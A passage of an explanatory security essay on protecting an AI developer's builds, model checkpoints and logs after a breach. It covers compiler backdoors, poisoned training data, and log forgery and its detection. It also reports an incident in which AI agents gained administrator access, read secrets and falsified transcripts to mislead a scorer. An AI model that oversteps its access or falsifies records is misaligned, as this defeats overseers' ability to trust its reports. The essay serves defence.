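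A fuller specification can rule out more backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that a team proved that a compiled version of Signal's encryption code matches a specification of what it should do. The proof would fail if a backdoor made this code violate the specification. The work took about 6.5 million lines of proof code, and agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to check.

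Even with a proof, people still have to get the specification right, and Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. Category, a blockchain developer, warns in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that a proof about a model of the software can miss bugs where the actual code departs from that model. Its account of its own work also describes a code-level proof that exposed a flaw ordinary review by Claude had missed.

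Even specialists in formal verification can leave customers unsure of what they have proved. In February 2026, Symbolic Software publicised five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code, in its *Cryspen Series* (2026). Bhargavan (2026) responded for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writing that developers should state what they have verified, against which specification and on what assumptions. The response also announced clearer documentation.

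A useful specification for the renewing authority could be as short as "the authority never signs a permit for a job that isn't on the approved list, or a permit that lasts more than 24 hours." Two people who had no part in writing the program could check that the formal version means the same thing, and after every change, an agent could redo the proof that the program meets the specification. The proof would still hold if an intruder added its own job to the approved list, so changes to the list would also need independent approval.

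## What do reproducible builds rule out?

Reviewers read source code, but machines run the files that a build system makes from it. A compiler translates the source into an executable, a file of instructions for the processor. Few people can read an executable, and nobody reads thousands of them. An intruder who controls the build can therefore hide a backdoor in the executable and leave the source clean. If responders then rebuild every container image from carefully reviewed code on the same build system, the new images will contain the backdoor too.

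A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets bit-for-bit identical output. A second party can then repeat the build on another machine and compare the outputs. If an intruder has tampered with only one of the machines, the outputs will differ.

### A clean repository and a signed backdoor

The software company SolarWinds sold a network management program called Orion to businesses and government agencies. In December 2020 it emerged that intruders had been adding a backdoor to Orion while the company was building it. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, describes the program the intruders had placed on a build server. The program waited for a build of Orion to start, replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, and put the original back when the build ended. It also checked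 that the original was the expected version, because a mismatch could have made the build fail, which would have led SolarWinds' developers to investigate. A scheduled task restarted the program whenever the server booted.

Krebs on Security (2021) reports that SolarWinds sent its customers an update containing the intruders' harmless test code in October 2019, and that the intruders were inserting the real backdoor by February 2020. SolarWinds signed the tampered version with its own key and distributed it as an ordinary update. According to SecurityWeek, the intruders were interested in only a few hundred of the customers who received it, and sent those customers further malicious programs.

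SolarWinds could have detected this tampering if it had been able to build Orion reproducibly and had repeated each build on a machine the intruders hadn't reached, because the two files would have differed. The mismatch might have appeared when the intruders inserted their test code, about four months before they added the backdoor. Requiring a second approval for every change would not have stopped them, because they never submitted a change for approval. Checking the signature would not have helped either, since it was genuine.

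### A backdoor that survives recompilation

The SolarWinds tampering depended on a program that someone could find on the build server. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, described a backdoor that needs no such program.

Thompson's argument starts from the fact that the compiler for the C language is itself written in C, so each version of the compiler builds the next. Suppose its developers want it to recognise a new abbreviation, `\v`, for the character with numeric code 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognise `\v`, so they write 11 in the compiler's source, build a new compiler and install it. They can then replace the 11 with `\v`, because the installed compiler translates `\v` to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler builds it into the next.

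A backdoor can pass from compiler to compiler in the same way. Thompson added two pieces of code to the compiler. One recognised the source of the Unix login program and made the compiled program accept an extra password. The other recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces. Once he had built a compiler containing them, he could delete both from the source. Every later compiler built with it would still contain them, and every login program those compilers built would accept the extra password.

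In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) traces the idea for the attack to a 1974 security study of the Multics operating system. He adds that the attack is fragile, because the hidden code may stop recognising its targets as their source changes. But an attacker can make the hidden code check for several patterns, so that some still work after others have failed.

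An agent needs only brief control of an AI developer's build tools to plant a backdoor in the compiler. Responders could later wipe every build server and review every line of source code, and still restore the backdoor by reinstalling the same compiler.

### Making two builds match

Two builds of the same source usually differ at first, even if nobody has tampered with either. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, divide the causes into details of the build environment that end up in the output, such as the time of day, and steps that vary by chance. Dates are by far the most common cause. A program that records when it was built will differ if it is rebuilt tomorrow, even if nothing else has changed.

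| Cause | What gets into the file | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The date of the build | Use the date of the last change to the source |
| Location | The folder where the build ran | Record only relative paths |
| File order | The order in which the disk lists files | Sort them first |
| Archive details | The name of the user who ran the build | Set a fixed value |
| Random or parallel steps | The order in which the steps finish | Fix the random seed and sort the results |
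| Unused memory | Whatever data was there before | Fill it with zeros |

The builders must also use the same version of every tool and library. Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, records the exact versions in a file, along with hashes of the resulting packages. Another builder can use this file to recreate the environment and repeat the build. The Guix distribution goes further by isolating each build from the rest of the machine. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) explains that Guix names every result after a hash of all the inputs, so changing the compiler version also changes the name.

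Debian's developers look for hidden differences by building each package twice in deliberately different conditions. Lamb and Zacchiroli report that the second build has more than 30 variations, including a clock set 18 months ahead, another language and a different system kernel. A special file system reverses the order in which files are listed for the build. Debian also runs a less demanding test, which repeats the original conditions as closely as possible and compares the result with the package that Debian distributes. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, acknowledges that some people call this test "easy" but argues that it checks what matters to users, which is whether anyone can reproduce the files they install.

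### Comparing results from several builders

Each builder publishes a signed statement that a given source and environment produced a file with a given hash. Before installing a downloaded file, a machine can quickly compute its hash and compare it with the published ones. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducibility brings users no benefit until independent parties rebuild the software and package managers act on the results.

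Few groups rebuild Linux distributions' packages. In the talk *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026), a longtime contributor to the reproducible builds effort, counts five or six that rebuild Debian's packages, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. Software that uses their results is new. In *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, kpcyrd (2025) announced an experimental tool that installs a Debian package only if enough of the user's chosen rebuilders have reproduced it.

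A company could run a similar scheme internally. Suppose it has three builders, and an intruder has a 5% chance of controlling each one, independently of the others. If machines accept a file only when all three results match, a backdoor added during the build gets through with probability

0.05^3 = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. The true chance is lower, because the intruder must also make all three builders produce identical bytes. The drawback is that one compromised builder can hold up a release, and there is a 14% chance that the intruder controls at least one.

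If two matching results out of three are enough, no single builder can block a release, but the chance of the backdoor getting through rises to about 0.7%, or one in 138. For privileged software, the company should probably require all three to match. A mismatch delays the release, but it also alerts the company to possible tampering, a warning SolarWinds never had.

The calculation assumes that the builders fail independently, and a reproducible build forces them to share a possible point of failure. They can get identical bytes only by using the same compiler. If there is a 1% chance that this compiler contains a backdoor like Thompson's, all three builders will reproduce it faithfully, and the overall chance of failure becomes

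0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101

This is 81 times the earlier figure, and it would still be about 1% with a fourth builder. A backdoored library included in every build has the same effect.

Some shared weaknesses are avoidable. Three build servers are not independent if one administrator account controls them all, if they fetch their tools from one artifact registry, or if agents running on one model maintain them. The company can give each server separate administrators and its own protected copy of the tools. It could also have an outside organisation run one of the servers, though this would mean sharing the source code.

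### Diverse double-compiling

A company can test for Thompson's backdoor by using a second, unrelated compiler. Wheeler calls this method diverse double-compiling and credits Henry Spencer with proposing it in a short 1998 post.

Suppose a company wants to check compiler A, which its developers built by compiling A's source with A itself. It also has compiler T, from a different origin, which can compile A's source. The check has four steps:

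1. Use A to compile A's source, and confirm that the result is identical to A. If it isn't, some input to the build is missing or varies by chance, and the company has to correct this first.
2. Use T to compile A's source. Call the result B.
3. Use B to compile A's source again. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will not be identical to A, because T and A translate the same source into different instructions. But A and B should behave the same way, since both are translations of A's source. For example, if two compilers each translate a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2, the resulting files will differ but both will print 4. A and B are themselves compilers, so they should produce identical files when they compile the same source, and C should therefore match A.

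Suppose A contains Thompson's backdoor. The first step doesn't reveal it, because A adds the backdoor whenever it compiles its own source. T doesn't add the backdoor when it produces B, so B doesn't add it when it produces C, and C differs from A. If an older compiler built A, the company uses T to compile the older compiler's source in the second step, and uses the result to compile A's source in the third.

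Wheeler formally proves that the method works under stated assumptions, and demonstrates it on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor. T can be slow or otherwise unsuitable for everyday work, as long as it contains no hidden code that affects the test. A company could also keep T secret, which would make it very hard for an attacker to prepare for the test. If A and T each have an independent 1% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. Even if both do, the test would miss A's backdoor only if T's backdoor inserted it.

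In practice, problems often begin at the first step. Wheeler found that organisations frequently fail to record enough information to rebuild their own compiler. A match in the last step shows only that A corresponds to its source, so people still have to review that source, and the older compiler's source if there was one, though this is far easier than reading executables.

### Building from a tiny seed

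A company can also avoid inheriting a compiler by starting its builds from a program small enough for a person to check completely. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that the distribution's graph of more than 22,000 packages now starts from a 357-byte program.

That is 714 digits in hexadecimal, the usual notation for raw bytes. The program converts hexadecimal text into the bytes it stands for. Its own source is hexadecimal text with comments added, so a reader can match every byte with an explanation. GNU Guix describes how this program builds a slightly more capable one, which builds the next, and how several such steps produce a simple compiler called M2-Planet. M2-Planet helps to build Mes, which includes a C compiler, and the usual GNU tools follow from there.

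StageX, a Linux distribution for servers, applies the same approach to container images, starting from 181 bytes and using no ready-made executables. AI developers' clusters run containers, so this is closer to what they need.

A backdoor could be anywhere in the source for the later steps, which is much larger than the tiny seed. The process also needs a processor and usually an operating system to run on, and Thompson warned that a well-installed backdoor in a processor's internal code would be almost impossible to detect. The company can run the whole process once, store the resulting compiler where no agent can write, and use that copy for routine builds. Diverse double-compiling is less work if the company already has a compiler it wants to keep, and the company can combine the two methods by using a compiler grown from a seed as T.

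### Signatures, provenance and hashes

Rebuilding everything in several places is expensive, so companies often rely on evidence about the original build instead. A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. Provenance adds which source and which build process produced the file. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry framework that grades this evidence. Version 1.0, published in 2023, defines three levels for builds:

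- **Level 1** requires a provenance statement.
- **Level 2** requires a hosted build service to create and sign the statement, so a developer can't simply write it by hand.
- **Level 3** requires the service to keep builds apart from one another, and to keep its signing key out of reach of the steps that developers write.

An agent that controlled one build job would find it much harder to forge provenance at SLSA level 3. But an intruder who controls the build service itself, as at SolarWinds, can make it sign false provenance. An early version of SLSA had a fourth level that called for reproducible builds where possible. Version 1.0 dropped that level, so a file can now reach the top level without anyone having rebuilt it.

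Signatures provide more assurance when each signer has done the build. StageX's *Release Process* describes maintainers who separately build every image and compare digests. If all the digests match, each maintainer signs a record that ties the image's name to its digest. An intruder who steals one maintainer's key can't produce the other signatures.

Machines also have to check that they have received the right file. If a job's description gives an image's hash as well as its name, the machine will reject a substitute like the one at OpenAI. A signature check alone is weaker, because the registry could supply an image that the company signed a year ago and that has known flaws. The expected hash has to come from a place the registry can't change, such as the signed list of approved jobs.

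This protects machines against a poisoned registry cache but not against a poisoned build cache, which stores finished parts of earlier builds for reuse. If an intruder replaces one of these parts, later builds will include the replacement. The service computes the hash and signs the provenance only afterward, so both match the tampered file. Guix's names don't prevent this by themselves, because each name comes from a hash of the inputs, not the stored result.

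SLSA's third level requires a build service to prevent one build from putting false entries in another build's cache. If the build is reproducible, a rebuild on a separate machine with an empty cache will also expose the tampering. Responders should clear the build cache before rebuilding anything, since the only drawback is the extra time it takes.

The table shows which kinds of tampering each check can detect, assuming that the intruder has not compromised the check itself.

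| Check | File swapped in a registry | Tampered build server or build cache | Backdoored compiler | Backdoor in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature or provenance from the build service | Yes, unless the substitute is an older signed file | No | No | No |
| Running by hash | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent rebuild with the same compiler | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independent rebuild, plus diverse double-compiling of the compiler | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

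The last column shows the main limit of everything described so far, which is that a reproducible build reproduces any backdoor in the source. The documentation for repro-threshold, kpcyrd's installation tool, gives XZ as its example of what the tool can't fix. Source review and reproducible builds therefore depend on each other, since neither is much use against an intruder who can attack the stage that the other protects.

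### How much software is reproducible?

Levsen reported in May 2026 that in forky, Debian's next version, rebuilders could reproduce 97.2% of packages for standard PC and server processors and 98.3% of packages that run on any processor. For trixie, the current stable version, the figures were 95.6% and 91.7%, respectively. Trixie's security updates, which administrators install in the greatest hurry, were lower at about 83%, although this was a small group with only 15 to 17 failing source packages.

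That month, Gevers announced that Debian's software would no longer let a new package into the next version if rebuilders couldn't reproduce it. The same applies to an existing package that stops being reproducible. Developers can request exceptions, and older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

Even if 97% of packages are reproducible, an intruder who can choose where to hide can use the rest. Levsen shows a computer on which 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible. An intruder who controlled Debian's build servers would put a backdoor in one of those 60, because a mismatch there would not raise suspicion. repro-threshold has a list of packages that users agree to trust blindly, because its developers found that a computer with only reproducible packages isn't yet practical.

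Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. The July 2026 report from the Reproducible Builds project (2026) summarises a study of F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had confirmed as reproducible when it published them. They could build 83%, and 94% of those were still identical, which is about 78% of the total. Missing dependencies caused roughly three quarters of the failed builds. A company that wants to rebuild last year's software after a breach should therefore store the tools and dependencies along with the source.

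Python packages are much less reproducible, which matters because AI developers use so many of them. Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, collected 12,180 releases of popular packages and set aside the 1,731 with compiled components, which their two rebuilding tools don't handle. One tool produced a package for 68% of the rest and the other for 57%. Of the rebuilt packages that could be compared, only 15% and 19%, respectively, were identical to the published files. AI training also relies heavily on compiled packages, which the study left out.

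Many of the differences are harmless, so Dietrich and colleagues built a tool that uses fixed rules to remove known kinds of harmless variation before comparing two packages. Among rebuilds from the same source, 60% and 79% were equivalent under these rules. This is a sensible compromise for software that a company doesn't control, but the company has to trust the rules. An intruder who finds a meaningful change that the rules ignore can make it without the comparison detecting it.

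Rebuilders also need to find the source that a package came from. According to Reproducible Builds, another study, of 2,984 Python packages, found that version labels in the repository led to the right source for only 85%. For the rest, reviewers would have had to check more than 10 million changes. Finding the source by matching file contents instead reduced this to under 65,000.

An AI developer is better placed with its own code, because it knows the exact source and controls the build. It could start with reproducible builds of the identity service, the orchestrator, the authority that renews job permits, and the compiler that builds all three, since a backdoor in any of these would undermine the defences around everything else.

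### Model checkpoints as build outputs

Like an executable, a checkpoint is a file that people can't read, and it is generated from inputs, in this case training code, data and settings. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting models from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) are particularly concerned about an intruder who trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the genuine one.

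Hashes and signatures work well against someone swapping one model file for another. The training system can sign each checkpoint as it saves it, and any machine that loads the checkpoint can check the signature. At 2 GB per second, hashing a one-terabyte checkpoint takes a little over eight minutes, and several machines can divide the work. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend regular checks that the model in use matches an approved hash, preferably through hardware that an intruder can't alter. They recommend that several people approve a new model before it goes into service. Compressing a model changes its hash, so a company that does this before using the model should treat compression as a separate build step, which a second machine can usually repeat exactly.

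No equivalent check exists while training is under way, because the weights change at every step and have no fixed hash to compare with. Repeating a large training run rarely gives the same weights, so comparing two runs is not a reliable substitute. One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the answer is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Training adds up numbers from thousands of chips, often in an order that depends on which chip finishes first. Each difference is tiny, but it affects the next step, and there may be hundreds of thousands of steps. Hardware failures and software updates during the run add more variation.

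Engineers can force the additions into a fixed order, but this usually slows the computation. Even then, repeating a three-month run on 10,000 accelerators would tie up as many accelerators for another three months, so a developer could hardly ask three independent builders to do it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping a full record of every training step for auditors, but note that storage would be a serious obstacle. For a one-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill 100 petabytes.

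A developer could instead repeat only a sample of the training. Suppose it saves and signs a checkpoint every 250 steps, which divides that run into 400 segments. An auditor picks 20 segments at random, reruns each from its signed checkpoint, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. This adds about 5% to the computation needed for training. If an intruder interfered with 40 of the segments, the auditor has about an 88% chance of repeating at least one of them. If the intruder interfered with only one, the chance is 5%. Unless the training is exactly repeatable, the auditor also has to tolerate small differences, so a small malicious change to the weights could go undetected.

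Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data a more likely route than direct changes to the weights, and none of these checks detects it. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of size. Those documents contain roughly 290,000 tokens (short pieces of text), while a frontier model may train on many trillions. If an intruder adds such documents to the data before training starts, the run proceeds normally, the signature on the weights is genuine, and repeating the run exactly would reproduce the backdoor. The signature shows where the weights came from and that nobody has changed them since, but not how the model will behave.

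Banerjee and Aarne think that testing a model's answers is unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger. Examining the model's internal workings can often reveal backdoors that such tests miss, but an adversary may design a backdoor to evade that examination too.

Thompson's argument has a rough counterpart in AI training, because developers increasingly use one model to write training data for the next. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass on its hidden aims through that data. They cite experiments on "subliminal learning", in which one model passed a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, but only when both came from the same base model. Generating the data with an unrelated model should therefore block that route, much as the second compiler in Wheeler's method keeps the first from passing on a backdoor. But the developer couldn't check the new model by looking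 for an exact match, because data from the two sources would produce different models even if both datasets were clean.

After a breach, responders can at least use dated signatures to tell how far back to go. If an agent gained write access to the training data on 3 March, responders can resume from the last checkpoint signed before that date, with a copy of the data that also predates the breach. They lose the training done since that checkpoint. If the agent had access before the run began, no checkpoint from the run is known to be good.

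## Can an intruder erase or falsify the logs?

Responders rely mostly on logs to learn when a breach began and what the intruder touched. If the intruder can rewrite the logs, responders may restore a copy that already contains a foothold. *SealFS* (Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz, 2021) notes that intruders usually forge the log files of a system they have broken into, to hide or fake evidence.

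Suppose an agent creates an administrator account and the identity service logs this. The agent could later delete the entry or change it to name a different account. It could also have stopped the logging beforehand, or made the service record an event that never happened.

Deletion and alteration affect entries that already exist. Defenders can detect both by comparing the log with something they saved earlier, and suitable storage can prevent both. Protecting storage doesn't help when an intruder stops an entry from reaching the log or sends a false one, because the log is then incomplete or false from the start.

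### Hash chains and forward-secure keys

In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and an intruder edits number 400. Its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 401. The intruder can correct entry 401, but that changes its hash too, so they have to correct every later entry as well. Anyone who saved the hash of entry 1,000 before the edit can see that it has changed. The log is therefore tamper-evident, meaning defenders can detect a change even if they couldn't prevent it.

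An intruder that controls the machine can recompute a chain of 600 hashes in a fraction of a second. If nobody else saved the original chain's last hash, the new chain will pass the same checks as the original.

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a cheap way to protect entries written before the intruder took over. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key. For each new entry, the logging machine does the following:

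1. It uses the current key to compute a tag covering the whole chain so far. Nobody can produce this tag without the key.
2. It hashes the key, and the result becomes the key for the next entry.
3. It erases the old key.

Cryptographers call such keys forward-secure. Hashing is practically impossible to reverse, so an intruder that takes over after entry 500 finds key 501 but can't work back to key 500. The intruder can delete old entries but can't forge replacements. The trusted machine can compute every key from the starting one, so it can check every tag and will detect missing entries when the two machines next communicate. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from the same sequence, which keeps the intruder from reading what defenders had recorded about it.

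The protection ends when an intruder takes over the machine. As Schneier and Kelsey point out, the machine will then log whatever the intruder wants. Old keys also have to be erased completely, because one that survives in a backup or a crash dump would let the intruder forge every entry from the time of that key onward. Whoever controls the trusted machine can compute all the keys and forge the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines regularly record one another's latest hashes, so that an intruder would have to rewrite several logs to change one.

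The method is designed for devices with poor connections, such as electronic wallets. A device with a fast, reliable link can instead send each entry to the trusted machine as soon as it is created, much as Cliff Stoll did by attaching a printer to a networked computer. A training cluster has such links, so its main defence should be to send entries away immediately, with forward-secure keys protecting any still waiting to be sent.

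### Merkle trees

When thousands of machines send their log entries to a central server, that server becomes the obvious target. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes the server can't be trusted and requires it to prove to outside auditors that it is behaving correctly.

To prove that an entry belongs to a hash-chained log, the server has to supply a hash for every later entry. In a log of about a million entries, the proof for an entry picked at random averages about half a million hashes, or 17 MB.

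A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. For a log of eight entries, the server hashes each entry, then combines neighbouring hashes into one each for entries 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. It combines those into hashes for entries 1–4 and 5–8, and finally into a single hash for all eight, called the root. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, modifying any record changes its hash, which in turn changes a hash at every level above it, up to the root.

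An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log with a given root. For entry 3, the server supplies three hashes, covering entry 4, entries 1–2 and entries 5–8. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4, which gives the hash for entries 3–4. Combining that with the hash for entries 1–2 gives the hash for entries 1–4, and combining that with the hash for entries 5–8 gives a root. If this matches the root the auditor already has, entry 3 is in the log and unchanged. To fake a proof, the server would need two different inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows how to find these for SHA-256, a standard hash function.

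Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 2^20 entries, or 1,048,576, needs 20 hashes, and a SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes:

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on 80 million events. It needed about 3 KB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log is the older version with entries added only at the end. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had four entries. That root is the hash for entries 1–4. When the log has eight entries, the server supplies the hash for entries 5–8. The auditor combines it with the saved root and checks whether the result matches the new root. If someone has altered entry 2 in the meantime, the server can't supply a hash that makes the result match the new root.

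The proof is longer if the old log's length isn't a power of two. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of websites' security certificates, gives an upper limit that works out at 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for a log of 2^20 entries. An auditor who stores only the latest root can thus check that the log is append-only, meaning that nobody has changed or removed an old entry.

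Companies sometimes have to delete old entries, for example to comply with privacy rules. Crosby and Wallach's design lets the server delete entries under a rule agreed in advance and prove that it hasn't deleted any others.

### One log, two histories

An intruder that controls the log server can still keep two versions of the log. It shows the identity service a version that includes the new administrator account, and shows the security team one that doesn't. The intruder adds entries only to the end of each version, so all the proofs for both are valid.

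Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users of their design must trust the log. Crosby and Wallach instead have clients pass the signed roots they receive to several auditors, who compare them. If two signed roots differ for the same number of entries, they are conclusive evidence that the server misbehaved.

A witness can prevent this deception. Mih (2026), a draft internet standard, defines a witness as a party other than the log's operator that receives signed roots and checks each against the earlier ones. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the log's server sends each new root with a consistency proof. The witness checks the proof against the last root it signed for that log, saves the new root, and returns a dated signature. Readers reject any root without enough witness signatures. Once a witness has signed one history, it won't sign a conflicting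 one, because no valid consistency proof connects them.

A single witness doesn't settle the matter. As a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds such logs, explained in 2022, a witness's signature means only that nobody has shown that witness a conflicting history. An intruder could send one version to one witness and the other version to another. Readers therefore have to require enough signatures that any two groups of signers overlap:

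shared witnesses ≥ 2 × signatures required − total number of witnesses

With five witnesses and four required signatures, any two groups of four share at least three members, so at least three witnesses would have to be dishonest for the deception to work. If readers require only three signatures, two groups may share just one witness, and corrupting that one is enough. The stricter rule makes the log somewhat less reliable, because it can keep running with one witness offline but not with two.

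Witnesses see only hashes, so an AI developer could use a university, an auditing firm or even a competitor as a witness, revealing only how fast its log grows. The protocol description lists one unfinished problem, how to make sure that the people monitoring a log aren't looking at an old version. Last night's log is genuine but doesn't contain this morning's entries. Because the signatures are dated, a security team can at least refuse any root whose signatures are more than, say, five minutes old.

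A witnessed log would have helped the investigators of the OpenAI incident. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, the day after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster running it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way but can't rule it out. If the registry had recorded each new item in a witnessed log, investigators could have checked everything written before 19 July against a root signed before that date.

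### Write-once storage

Hashes and witnesses expose tampering, but an intruder with control of the server can still erase the entire log. Responders would know that evidence was missing but not what it contained. No cryptographic method can prevent deletion, according to Schneier and Kelsey. Preventing it requires write-once media, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. Storage software can imitate such media by refusing to delete or overwrite a file before a set date.

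Crosby and Wallach object that the security of write-once appliances depends on the appliance working correctly, whereas a tamper-evident log has to produce proof that it is working correctly. A flaw in the storage software or an administrator who can change the retention date could make deletion possible again.

Write-once storage therefore needs a separate administrator, whose account and login system are not connected to the ones being logged. If the secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July had included the password for such a store, its retention dates might have done very little to protect the logs.

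| What the intruder does | Tamper-evident log with witnesses | Write-once storage, separate administrator | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes past entries | Reveals it | Prevents it until the retention period ends | A second copy |
| Alters past entries | Reveals it | Prevents it until the retention period ends | A second copy |
| Stops new entries | No effect | No effect | Heartbeats, and records from other systems |
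| Writes false entries | No effect | No effect | Records from other systems |

A company can reasonably use both, since witnesses will expose a failure of the storage, and the storage keeps evidence that witnesses can't restore. The expense is modest. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if it passed the signing to other hardware. The higher rate comes to 1.1 TB a week, or about 57 TB a year, and the checkpoints from a large training run can take up that much space. The company needs to limit how much each job may log, because an intruder could otherwise fill the store with junk that nobody can delete.

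### Missing entries

A machine that has stopped logging looks like a machine with nothing to log. To tell them apart, engineers use a heartbeat, a short numbered message that each machine sends at fixed intervals whether or not anything has happened. If the interval is ten seconds and the log server raises an alert after three missed heartbeats, defenders learn of a silenced machine within about 30 seconds. Each heartbeat can also carry the latest hash of the machine's log, so an intruder can't rewrite entries older than the last heartbeat without being detected.

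Machines also go silent for harmless reasons. If each of 10,000 machines loses contact once a month, the security team gets about 333 alerts a day and will soon stop investigating them. An automatic response would work better. For example, the authority that renews job permits could refuse to renew any on a silent machine until someone has wiped it. A fault in the log server would then make all 10,000 machines appear silent, so the rule needs an exception for that case, subject to staff approval.

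Heartbeats only reveal when a machine stops sending logs entirely. An intruder who controls the machine can keep the heartbeats going while leaving out incriminating log entries. The company can test for this by doing something harmless that should trigger an alert and checking that the alert arrives. OpenAI says it is adding automated probers that regularly test whether its controls are working.

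Defenders can also look for gaps by comparing two records of the same events. METR picked 100 random messages from the board and searched for the action that had posted each one in the agents' transcripts, which record what each agent wrote, did and received in reply. It concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it. Most transcripts had small pieces missing, partly because container resets had wiped an agent's most recent records. METR saw no sign that any agent had caused such a gap on purpose by 13 July. A reset would also have wiped the traces of a successful attempt, which weakens this evidence, but METR is fairly confident because of the agents' long history of failures.

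The company can also make an action take effect only if it's logged. Laurie and colleagues intend browsers and other programs eventually to refuse any website certificate that isn't in a public log. An intruder who obtained a false certificate would then have to publish it where the website's owner could see it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a similar system already in use for the Go programming language. A public log holds the digest of every Go software package, so anyone who releases a malicious version also creates an entry they can't hide.

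An AI developer's services could likewise reject any administrator account or container image that doesn't come with an inclusion proof. An agent that created either one would then have to record it in a log that the agent can't edit before any service would accept it. This doesn't prevent actions that no other system has to accept, such as reading a file on a machine the agent already controls.

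### Recording from outside the machine

A machine's logs, like measurements of accelerator use, need to be checked against records kept on other systems, such as the network switches that carry its traffic or the identity service that receives its requests. An intruder would then have to break into each of these systems separately and falsify all the records consistently.

AI agents are in one respect easier to record than human intruders, because everything an agent decides to do first appears as text from a model. The model usually runs on different servers from the agent's commands, so the developer can save the text before it reaches the machine where the commands run. An agent that gains full control of that machine still can't erase or change the saved text.

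The results of the commands are less reliable, because they come from the machine that the agent may control. A transcript therefore mixes text that is hard for an agent to falsify with results that can already be false when they arrive, and storing the transcript in a Merkle tree wouldn't correct them.

### The falsified transcripts of July 2026

Agents falsified some of the transcripts in the OpenAI incident. METR evaluated roughly 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence that at least 96 of them, about 7%, did not match in places what the machine had actually done. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in such tampering. Wherever METR saw agents explain why, they were trying to mislead the scorer rather than people.

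All the cases METR found were small tests that were easy to spot once someone looked. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its automated search missed several known cases, including one involving the agent that started the main board. It also can't rule out a falsification good enough to leave no trace, but it argues that agents would probably have made some middling attempts first, and it saw none. The agents' preparations also remained visible in their transcripts, as one would expect if they could falsify results but not their own earlier text.

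OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors "ultimately see". This more reassuring account seems to conflict with the earlier one, unless the two are about different records or different kinds of tampering.

Agents could edit or delete log files inside their own containers, and some did. Some agents concluded that these files weren't the official record, and METR agrees. METR found no agent that had changed its official transcript after it was recorded. The two accounts therefore agree about the erasure of past entries, at least up to 13 July, when METR's evidence stops. METR warns that the agents' wider access to OpenAI's systems after that date might have made such erasure possible.

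OpenAI's and METR's accounts are harder to reconcile on false results. METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, and it guesses that a grader checking how an agent had reached its answer would have read similar transcripts. OpenAI's monitors may use some other record, collected further from the agents' machines, but its report doesn't describe one. More likely, nobody altered the stored records, but a few were false from the start. In that case OpenAI's statement is true of the storage but gives little reason to believe everything in the transcripts.

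The statement is also less reassuring about this evaluation than it first appears. The falsified passages may have misled no grader or monitor only because none was reading them. The agents wrongly thought that a grader would read their transcripts, and the monitoring system that OpenAI now uses to read agents' reasoning wasn't running at the time. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to verify it, so its findings can't count as support for OpenAI's wording.

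### An alert is not a decision

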